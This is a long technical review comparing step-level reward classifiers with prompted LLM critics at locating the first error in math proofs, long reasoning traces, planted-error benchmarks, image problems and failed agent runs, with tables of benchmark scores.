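A step classifier is most useful when checking the final answer would miss the error. *ProcessBench* contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues scored classifiers on these separately. Averaged over the four problem sets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the error in 53.9% of these solutions, the 72B version in 58.1%, and the PRM800K classifier in 38.2%. No earlier open classifier from another group reaches 30%.

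These averages give a quarter of the weight to GSM8K, which has only seven such cases, so pooling all 521 gives a clearer comparison. On the pooled cases, the 7B classifier gets 56% and the 72B one gets 66%, so the larger model's advantage is about 10 points rather than 4. The best earlier open classifier, EurusPRM-Stage2, gets 21%. Skywork-PRM-7B has the highest average of the earlier open classifiers, 27.8%, but drops to 17% when the cases are pooled, because its average was raised by succeeding on four of the seven GSM8K cases.

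The classifier that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels averages 3.8% on these cases, as expected, since rollouts tend to mark this kind of step as correct. Even the 72B classifier misses or misplaces about a third of the errors, so the reasoning can still be wrong when the final answer is right and no step is flagged.

### Training without step labels

Two methods from 2026 avoid step labels altogether. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither human labels nor known answers. They begin with what a language model already "believes" about each step, as measured by its next-word probabilities. After every step, they compare the probabilities of the symbols "+" for correct and "−" for incorrect. The score for a first error at step j is

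S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_(t<j) log p_t⁺

where p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the two probabilities after step t and add up to 1. If the first three steps have "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, an error at index 2 scores log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or the logarithm of about 0.50. For a verdict of "no error", the score adds up log p_t⁺ over all the steps.

The researchers then put about 13 solutions into one long text, each marked with a proposed error location, and score them together. The earlier marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones, which should make the later probabilities more reliable. But the joint score can also be high when every solution has the same verdict, such as "no error", so they penalize batches in which more than about three quarters of the verdicts are either "first step wrong" or "no error". Finally, they train a step classifier to propose the locations that score best.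 It starts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that supplies the probabilities, and at test time it reads one solution at a time.

On *ProcessBench*, this classifier beats a prompted judge built on the same model on all four sets, with an average F1 of 48.4 against 37.2. (The "up to 15%" improvement in the paper's summary refers to error accuracy on Omni-MATH. The gains in F1 range from 8.5 to 13.3 points.)

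But the judge in this comparison picks the location with the highest S(j) in each solution separately, without writing any reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues had the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, write a critique, it averaged 50.5 with one greedy answer and 52.2 with a vote over eight answers, both slightly above the unsupervised classifier.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
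|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without reasoning | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Unsupervised classifier | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Written critique, one greedy answer | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Written critique, vote of eight | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

The prompts differ between the two papers, so small gaps in this table are not reliable. Still, unsupervised training seems to recover most of what the model gains by reasoning in words, and there is no sign that it adds more. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

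The second method, from Jia and colleagues in June 2026, needs known final answers but no rollouts. It assumes that a solution is wrong if any initial sequence of its steps contains an error. The classifier outputs an error probability p_t after each step, and a formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution. Training compares that probability with whether the final answer was wrong.

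The obvious formula is to take the largest p_t. When the researchers tried this, the classifier soon learned to output values near zero until the last step and judge the answer there. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

p = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, but every step gets some, so the early ones still affect the result. As α increases, the result moves from near the maximum probability toward the plain average. Suppose the five steps of the cosine solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. With α = 1, which the researchers used in their main tests, p is 0.72, between the plain average of 0.58 and the maximum of 0.9.

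Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores an F1 of 40.2 when trained this way on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only their final answers, and 27.8 when trained on the same solutions with their rollout labels. The 12-point gain from discarding the step labels is strong evidence of how misleading they were. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 37.6 without the step labels and 21.8 with them.

The lead over the best competing method is smaller, at 2 points for the 7B model. That method, PQM, ranks steps by their estimated chance of success and does better on the two olympiad-level sets. Ding and colleagues' method scores 29.1 in this comparison, compared with the 56.8 they reported. Jia and colleagues ran it on different problems and with a different rollout model, MetaMath-Llemma-7B, so its success appears to depend heavily on the problems and rollout model used.

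Final answers are imperfect labels too, since a flawed solution with a right answer counts as sound. Jia and colleagues took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and trained the classifier only on whether each one contained an error anywhere. With Qwen3-4B as the base model and α = 0.2, it scored 64.3, close to a version trained on the full step labels. They then replaced a fifth of the sound solutions with flawed ones labelled sound, and the score fell only to 62.0. The method evidently tolerates some false labels, although experts found flaws in well over a fifth of right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH. The 64.3 also depended on labels from people who had read the solutions, so it doesn't show what final answers alone can achieve.

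None of these label-free scores comes near the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The training method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improves on a supervised classifier from the same set-up by 9.2% and beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH set by 4.2%. Qwen's classifier, which was trained on many more step labels, still has the best overall result in that comparison. A classifier trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels has a very low F1.

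## Which method finds the errors in Olympiad proofs written by frontier models?

By late 2025, *ProcessBench* had become easy for strong critics. In *OPV* (2025), most long-reasoning models scored an F1 above 90 at detecting whether a *ProcessBench* solution contained an error, though this score does not measure whether they identified the right step. The benchmark's solutions come from models without extended reasoning, which tend to make elementary mistakes, and nearly all of its problems have a short final answer.

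*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 prompted critics with six step classifiers on a harder test, which uses solutions that the leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad problems. The strongest critics did clearly better than any classifier, but the best classifier still beat nine of the 23 critics.

### How Pandit and colleagues built the test

The 80 problems come from ten competitions and became public between July 2024 and July 2025. Nearly half were candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem and split it into steps. The researchers removed badly formed solutions, leaving 200 with 1,860 steps in total.

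A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded every step of the 200 solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The published accuracies imply that 42 solutions are sound and 158 are flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions and got four entirely right.

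The annotators graded strictly. Each step had to be justified as well as true, and a solution had to meet the conditions of any theorem it cited. If a solution said that a second case "follows similarly", the annotators checked that it did. They also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own reasoning was fine. When a proof left out a case, no particular sentence was at fault, so they marked the last step. A critic that names the place where the missing case belonged therefore gets no credit for location, although it has found the flaw.

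The critics' instructions were looser than the annotators' guidelines. The instructions define a wrong step as one that contains a mathematical error or a logical inconsistency, or is based on an earlier error, and never mention missing justification. This difference may explain some of the critics' apparent leniency, but it cannot explain the gaps between critics, because they all had the same instructions.

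Of the 200 items, 78.5% are open-ended, meaning that they ask for a proof or another response that cannot be checked against a short answer key, compared with 10.3% in *ProcessBench*. When a problem has a short answer, a critic can work it out, or remember it from training, and compare it with the last line of the solution. If the two differ, the solution contains an error, and the critic can search backwards for it. This does not work on a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and a flawed proof usually ends with the same sentence as a sound one, so the critic has to judge the steps. It may have seen an official proof in training, but this helps less when the solution takes a different route.

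### Strong critics win, weak critics lose

The prompt asking critics to locate the first error was nearly the same as in *ProcessBench*. Each critic answered once per solution, and reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting.

| Verifier | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
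| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step classifier | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step classifier | 25.6 | 44.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 10.1 | 42.9 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, step classifier | 5.5 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scores 32 points higher than the best classifier, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 23 points higher. All fourteen critics that score above the classifier are reasoning models. General models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all score below it.

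The score of the trained classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 here, and the older prompted critics fell at least as far. With a single greedy answer on each benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dropped from 58.5 to 16.4 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 55.1 to 2.5. Trained classifiers also still beat prompted critics of the same model generation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 21 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label its training data, and the 7B classifier scores twice as high as the prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

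Pandit and colleagues suggest that classifiers do badly because they predict whether the solution will succeed instead of whether the step is correct. This fits classifiers trained on rollout labels, but it fits the Qwen classifiers less well because their training data went through consensus filtering. A simpler explanation is that rollouts need a known answer, so the training data could hardly have included proofs. The problems are also harder than those in *ProcessBench*, the models writing the solutions are stronger, and the grading is stricter. All of these factors changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

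The classifiers' scores are less certain than the critics'. The rates for the four newer classifiers are consistent with scoring on only 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, half of the benchmark. The researchers set the thresholds on 100 randomly chosen solutions from the same benchmark, so the scores come from either those 100 or the other 100. If they come from the solutions used for tuning, they are slightly inflated. With 18 sound solutions, changing the verdict on one of them moves correct accuracy by almost 6 points, and the standard error of the 72B classifier's F1 is about 5 points. GPT-5's lead is far too large to be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4's 2-point lead could easily be.

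### Is the best classifier worse than random guessing?

Pandit and colleagues write that even the best classifiers perform "significantly below random guess performance" at locating errors. Their random guesser scores 50% on both error accuracy and correct accuracy, which gives it a balanced F1 of 50.

That baseline suits a yes-or-no question, where a verifier that flips a coin correctly judges about half of the flawed solutions and half of the sound ones. In this task, an error accuracy of 50% means naming the exact step in half of the flawed solutions, which average 9.3 steps along with the sound ones. Random guessing does far worse, with an F1 of about 12.5 for nine steps at the best rate of guessing "no error", as calculated earlier for OlympiadBench.

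The 72B classifier's F1 of 37.3 is well above what random guessing would score, even if the guesser were told which solutions were flawed. Such a guesser would pass every sound solution and, by picking a random step in each flawed one, name the right step in one out of nine, for an F1 of 2 × 100 × 11.1 / 111.1, or 20. The two Skywork classifiers, at 8.4 and 7.5, score below this random baseline, as does Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

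The 72B classifier scores 64.9 at detecting whether a solution contains any error, above the appropriate baseline of 50. It raises an alarm in 64 of the 82 flawed solutions but flags the right step in only 23. It also raises an alarm in 8 of the 18 sound solutions, and some of its alarms in flawed solutions are presumably false too, with the real error elsewhere in the solution.

### Why weak critics miss the errors

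The researchers also asked the critics to judge every step. Weaker critics accept about the same share of correct steps as stronger ones, but they catch far fewer wrong steps. GPT-5 accepts 94% of the correct steps and catches 79% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepts 98% and catches 44%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also accepts 98% but catches only 10%, so it passes nearly every step.

The ranking of the critics roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suspect that a critic needs some minimum solving ability before it can check proofs. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted two flawed solutions, for example. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Both solutions read like ordinary mathematics,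 and a critic has to check for missing steps to catch the errors.

Zhou and colleagues saw something similar on easier problems. When Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step in *ProcessBench*, its critique tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. They then compared the model's internal state just before it wrote a correct rejection with its state just before a false acceptance. Adding the difference to the model's internal state while it checked new solutions made it stricter. The critic therefore seems to form at least part of its verdict before it writes its reasoning about the step, which would explain why that reasoning often contributes so little to the verdict.

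Leniency only partly explains the results for first-error location. When asked directly for the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct locates 16 of the 158 errors and passes only 18 of the 42 sound solutions. When asked to judge every step, it accepts 97% of the correct ones, so the form of the question matters a good deal.

### Asking for a verdict on every step

When a critic judges each step, the first step it marks wrong can also be taken as the error's location. Pandit and colleagues found that, compared with asking for the location directly, this raised balanced F1 for 12 of the 23 critics and lowered it for 11. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse.

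The researchers' hypothesis is that judging each step forces a closer look, which helps a capable critic find errors. The published accuracies allow a check, because they can be turned back into counts:

| Critic | Errors located (of 158), direct → every step | Sound solutions passed (of 42), direct → every step | Balanced F1, direct → every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 → 107 | 33 → 36 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
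| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 81 | 22 → 34 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63 → 67 | 22 → 38 | 45.3 → 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 → 38 | 34 → 41 | 39.3 → 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 48 → 32 | 37 → 41 | 45.2 → 33.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 → 10 | 39 → 41 | 21.3 → 11.9 |

GPT-5 locates more errors when it has to judge every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro locates two fewer, and its entire gain comes from raising twelve fewer false alarms. Of the 23 critics, 19 passed more sound solutions in this longer format. The format therefore mainly makes critics more willing to accept a solution, perhaps because asking for "the first incorrect step" suggests that there is one. This helps critics that raised too many false alarms and hurts those that were already too lenient.

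Even with the better format, GPT-5, the strongest critic, places its first mark on the right step in only 107 of the 158 flawed solutions. It places that mark on the wrong step in 41 and marks no step wrong in the other ten. Some of the 41 may reflect the convention for omitted cases, or a disagreement about how much justification a step needs.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of giving a critic more computation and scored both on individual steps. One was to let the critic reason for longer. OpenAI's models have low, medium and high effort settings, and moving from low to high raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its low-effort score.

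The researchers also tried voting. They sampled 32 verdicts per solution from gpt-oss-20B at low effort, drew groups of 4 to 16 from them, and took the majority label for each step. Voting barely changed the score, which stayed well below that of a single high-effort answer. They reason that combining rushed readings cannot replace a careful one because each step has to be worked through in order.

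Voting also fails when a critic's usual verdict is wrong, as it did for some critics on *ProcessBench*. Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw each time it reads the proof. If it reads the proof five times, it has an 83% chance of noticing the flaw at least once, but only a 16% chance of noticing it in a majority of the readings.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds a flaw. The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops once it finds an error. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs where the task is only to judge whether a proof is fully correct, it raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3. The model caught 82% of the flawed proofs, up from about 66%, but the share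 of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Majority voting made almost no difference in their tests.

*Reasoning Jury* reports the same pattern on the individual steps of *Hard2Verify*, using panels of three to five critics. A majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the critics seldom agreed on which ones were wrong. Pooling all the critics' objections gave most of the benefit of a panel. Pooling is riskier than either of these tests suggests when the task is to locate the first error, because each extra reading could wrongly flag an earlier step.

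### Models checking their own proofs

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and also served as critics, so Pandit and colleagues could see how each model graded its own solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted correct steps more often when they had written them. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's.

Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three critics to catch. Gemini's errors were the hardest for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself. GPT-5 judged its own proofs more reliably than Gemini judged its own. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, regardless of which model wrote them, but had difficulty finding the errors of the two stronger models.

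The researchers then compared, for each problem, the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was almost always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking a proof is easier than writing one. But even a weak critic could pass this test. If a model gets 60% of its steps right and then approves all of them without checking, it has also judged 60% correctly. Catching a single error without raising a false alarm would then make the second share higher. The result does show that these models catch some of their own errors.

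### What newer models change

Every model in this comparison dates from 2025 or earlier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 on judging whether whole *Hard2Verify* solutions are sound. The models scored between 81.0 and 86.0 in balanced accuracy, the plain average of accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, compared with 89.7 for GPT-5 in the original study. Because the prompts differ, these results are not evidence of a decline, but they don't show progress either. With the original step-by-step prompt, *Reasoning Jury* similarly reports a balanced F1 of 85.3 for GPT-5.4 on individual steps, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8.

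Errors in the labels may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs from IMO-GradingBench that human graders had marked fully correct and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had overlooked. In nine more it had found a minor error, and its objections to the other two were baseless. If some of the 42 solutions labeled sound in *Hard2Verify* have similar flaws, a better critic loses points for finding them.

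Some newer models are still lenient. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests verifiers on more advanced proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejects only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepts 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejects 73.3% of the invalid ones. When the critics also had to locate the error and give the right reason for rejecting the proof, the share of invalid proofs they handled correctly fell by an average of 12 percentage points.

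*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer figure for exact location. Prompted directly, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 72.3% of 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory, including both sound and flawed ones. By the same measure, GPT-5 scores 66.0% on *Hard2Verify* when asked directly and 71.5% when asked for a verdict on every step. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's figure to 81.4% by splitting each proof into smaller inferences and checking suspicious ones with the help of Lean, accepting a formal result only if the formal statement matched the original claim. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 detected most of the flawed proofs but misplaced the error in about a quarter of them, so closer checks of individual inferences address most of what a strong critic still gets wrong.

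## Does the result hold for long reasoning, planted errors and subjects other than mathematics?

On olympiad proofs, the strongest prompted critic beat the best step classifier by more than 30 points. The lead is smaller in other settings and disappears in some. Researchers have rarely scored methods in these settings on locating the first error, so most of the results are not comparable with balanced F1 scores or with one another.

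### Long reasoning in several subjects

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, with false starts and second thoughts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 such texts by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problems cover mathematics (562), programming (373), physics, chemistry and biology (154), and general reasoning (147). The texts average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections, about 16 per text, and annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked the faulty sections.

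A verifier has to find every faulty section, not only the first. Its score is the standard F1 on faulty sections, averaged over texts. Critics listed the faulty sections in words. For classifiers, He and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation below the classifier's mean score, because they doubted that thresholds from shorter solutions would carry over.

| Verifier, DeltaBench F1 | Mathematics | Programming | Sciences | General | All |
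|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k, prompted | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 33.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 24.2 | 29.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 28.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step classifier | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step classifier | 24.2 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 35.8 | 26.4 |

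The best critic leads the best classifier by almost 12 points, but that classifier beats 11 of the 17 critics. Its rank depends on the subject, as it beats 14 critics on mathematics but only three on programming. Its developers trained it on mathematics, and none of the leading classifiers in the comparison specialises in code, so their programming scores mostly measure how well mathematical training transfers.

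o1-mini leads Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 14 points on *ProcessBench* and trails it by 9 here. He and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage as critics of long reasoning, which is hard to square with their dominance on *Hard2Verify*. The task may explain part of it. o1-mini reports only 23% of the faulty sections, and a critic that stops after the first serious error would lose nothing on *ProcessBench* but a lot on DeltaBench.

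Critics got worse as the texts grew longer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on texts of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic scored markedly lower at 4,000 to 7,000. The classifiers' scores were more stable, though lower overall. He and colleagues say this is because classifiers work through the sections in order, while a critic has to handle the whole text at once. Harder problems also tend to produce longer texts, so some of the critics' decline may be due to difficulty.

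### Errors planted in correct solutions

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, started from correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain specified mistakes. The result is 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false claims, steps that contradict other steps, rules applied where they do not hold, and false statements made with great confidence.
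- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and statements altered so subtly that they still look right. It also includes 165 items with correct alternative solutions, which test for false alarms.

The metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. Random guessing scores 50.

| Verifier, PRMScore | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
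| Humans | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted (394 items only) | 64.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step classifier | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step classifier | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted | 55.1 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 57.4 |

The critics' overall lead of 0.6 points comes entirely from the simplicity group. A redundant step is usually true, so a classifier trained to separate right from wrong steps should accept it. ReasonEval-7B, a classifier that also assesses redundancy, scores 61.0 on redundant steps, against 50.4 for the 72B Qwen classifier. The Qwen classifier has the highest score of all the models on soundness, the group closest to ordinary mathematical errors. It also beats the prompted model from its own family by 11 points overall, in line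 with the same-model comparisons on *ProcessBench*.

Planting errors lets researchers know where each error is and what kind it is, and because the items share a source, differences between categories reflect the type of error more than the difficulty of the problems. But GPT-4o introduced these errors on instruction, whereas a model makes natural errors while attempting a correct solution. On average, the first wrong step in *PRMBench* is the eighth of about thirteen and only two steps are wrong, so most of the steps after the error are still correct. In a natural solution, later steps usually build on the mistake. A verifier might therefore catch a planted error just because it is inconsistent with the steps around it.

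The overall score also depends on the mix of categories, and the researchers gave all but one category roughly 750 items. In practice, circular reasoning is probably less common than false claims. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted just over 92% of the modifications as correct, so a lead of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful. Planted errors are much more useful for finding out which mistakes a verifier misses than for choosing a verifier.

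Song and colleagues also tested how well classifiers pick the best of eight solutions, which measures task success rather than error location. Math-Shepherd, the classifier with the lowest PRMScore (47.0), scored slightly higher on this test than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%).

### Errors sorted by reasoning pattern

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a similar way but sorted them by the reasoning pattern of the faulty step. They trained a model to write solutions with each step labelled by one of six patterns. GPT-4o then inserted errors of 20 types, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results, leaving 2,995 flawed solutions.

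All five prompted critics beat all six classifiers. o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, came first with a PRMScore of 75.7, and GPT-4o was the weakest critic with 70.8. The best classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0. The comparison includes no open critic as small as the classifiers, and it leaves out the 72B version of the best classifier. Averaging the published scores within each pattern shows where the gap lies:

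| Pattern | What the step does | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Restates the problem | 60.1 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Decomposition | Splits it into parts | 57.2 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| Regather | Collects relevant facts | 59.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion | 71.0 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Integration | Combines conclusions | 79.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Verification | Checks earlier steps | 65.8 | 75.1 | 74.9 |

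The classifier beats GPT-4o on deduction and integration but does worse on the rest, most clearly on verification and decomposition. Li and colleagues suspect that deductions dominate the training data of classifiers, which would explain this. The classifier's threshold for passing a step may also be too lenient, which could account for some of the gap. It passes 90.8% of the right steps but catches only 42.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 82.6% and 69.0% for o3-mini.

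The two planted-error benchmarks give very different results for the older classifiers. Math-Shepherd is last on *PRMBench* but the second-best classifier on the other, with 64.4. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 65.1 on *PRMBench* but 43.6 on the other, which is worse than guessing. Both research groups used the same kind of score, so a single result on planted errors is weak evidence about any one classifier.

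### Logic and sorting tasks

The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors comes from Tyen and colleagues. Their 2023 benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, supplied the early comparison with a small trained classifier. Their best critic, GPT-4, gave the right location in only 52.9% of cases, averaged over the five tasks. The tasks were easy for people, since annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four they labelled.

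von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the benchmark again with reasoning models. They compare these with a GPT-4 average of 39.8%, which comes from asking about the whole solution at once. GPT-4's better result, from a yes-or-no question about each step, is the fairer baseline, and most of the reasoning models beat that too.

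| Location accuracy (%) | Small classifier, 2023 | GPT-4, asked about each step | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 64.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 37.7 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 26.0 | 42.7 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Matching brackets | 33.6 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Average | 25.1 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 83.7 |

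Reasoning seems to explain much of the improvement, at least on some tasks. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 50.8 on word sorting, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version, but the two are level on arithmetic.

The improvement matters in practice because, in simulations by Tyen and colleagues, having a model redo its solution from the supposed error corrected more answers than it spoiled once location accuracy reached about 60 to 70%. o3 exceeds that range on four tasks and falls within it on word sorting. The 2023 classifier is much less accurate than these critics, but it was a small, early model, so its scores are weak evidence of what a modern classifier could do.

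### Problems with images

The reasoning in a solution can be valid but start from a misread diagram. Misread images are the main cause of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of step-labelled solutions to problems that combine images and text. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges with trained PRMs on this benchmark, using macro-F1 over individual steps, which gives right and wrong steps equal weight.

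The best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1, while VisualPRM-8B, an earlier trained model, scored 62.0. VisualPRM-8B beat four of the six prompted judges, including Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 58.5 despite having about thirty times as many parameters. The researchers' own model, EVPV-PRM, scored 67.5, level with Gemini.

EVPV-PRM is a step classifier with an extra check on what the solution claims to see. The model writing the solution lists the visual fact behind each step, such as "the radius is 2". A second trained model extracts facts from the image once per problem, and a matching procedure turns the agreement between the two lists into a reliability r between 0 and 1. The classifier's probability u that a step is correct becomes a reward of 2u − 1. For steps that depend on the image, the program multiplies that reward by

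α(r) = σ(β(r − τ))

where τ is a reliability threshold and β sets how sharply the factor changes around it. When r is low, the reward shrinks towards zero.

This factor is always positive, so it can weaken a verdict but not reverse it. If zero is the dividing line between right and wrong steps, the multiplication changes no verdicts, and any gain in macro-F1 must come from elsewhere, probably from the extracted facts. Wang and colleagues also gave these facts to the prompted judges in a second round of tests, which raised Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6. When both have the facts, the best critic leads the best trained model by about a point. The paper's best-of-eight results measure task success, not how well the models locate errors.

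### Failed agent runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing the web, running code or exchanging messages with other agents. Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for failure attribution and three ways to prompt a critic: showing it the whole log at once, showing it the log one step at a time, or repeatedly asking it which half of the log contains the mistake.

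The usual measure is step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the probability of naming exactly the right step. Every run in these tests has failed, so "no error" is never the right answer and the tests have no equivalent of correct accuracy. They therefore don't penalize a method that would raise constant false alarms on successful runs.

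Researchers also disagree about which step should count as the error. In Who&When, it is the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If an agent opens the wrong web page but could still go back, the click may count as the error under the first definition but would not under the second.

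*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It includes StepFinder, a step classifier trained on runs with planted errors, and ErrorProbe, a prompting method that analyses the run in one stage and verifies the diagnosis in another.

| Step accuracy (%) | Who&When, automated | Who&When, handcrafted | CORRECT-Error | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
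|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 14.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, ErrorProbe | 38.6 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ErrorProbe | 39.7 | 21.8 | 55.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, StepFinder classifier | 15.9 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
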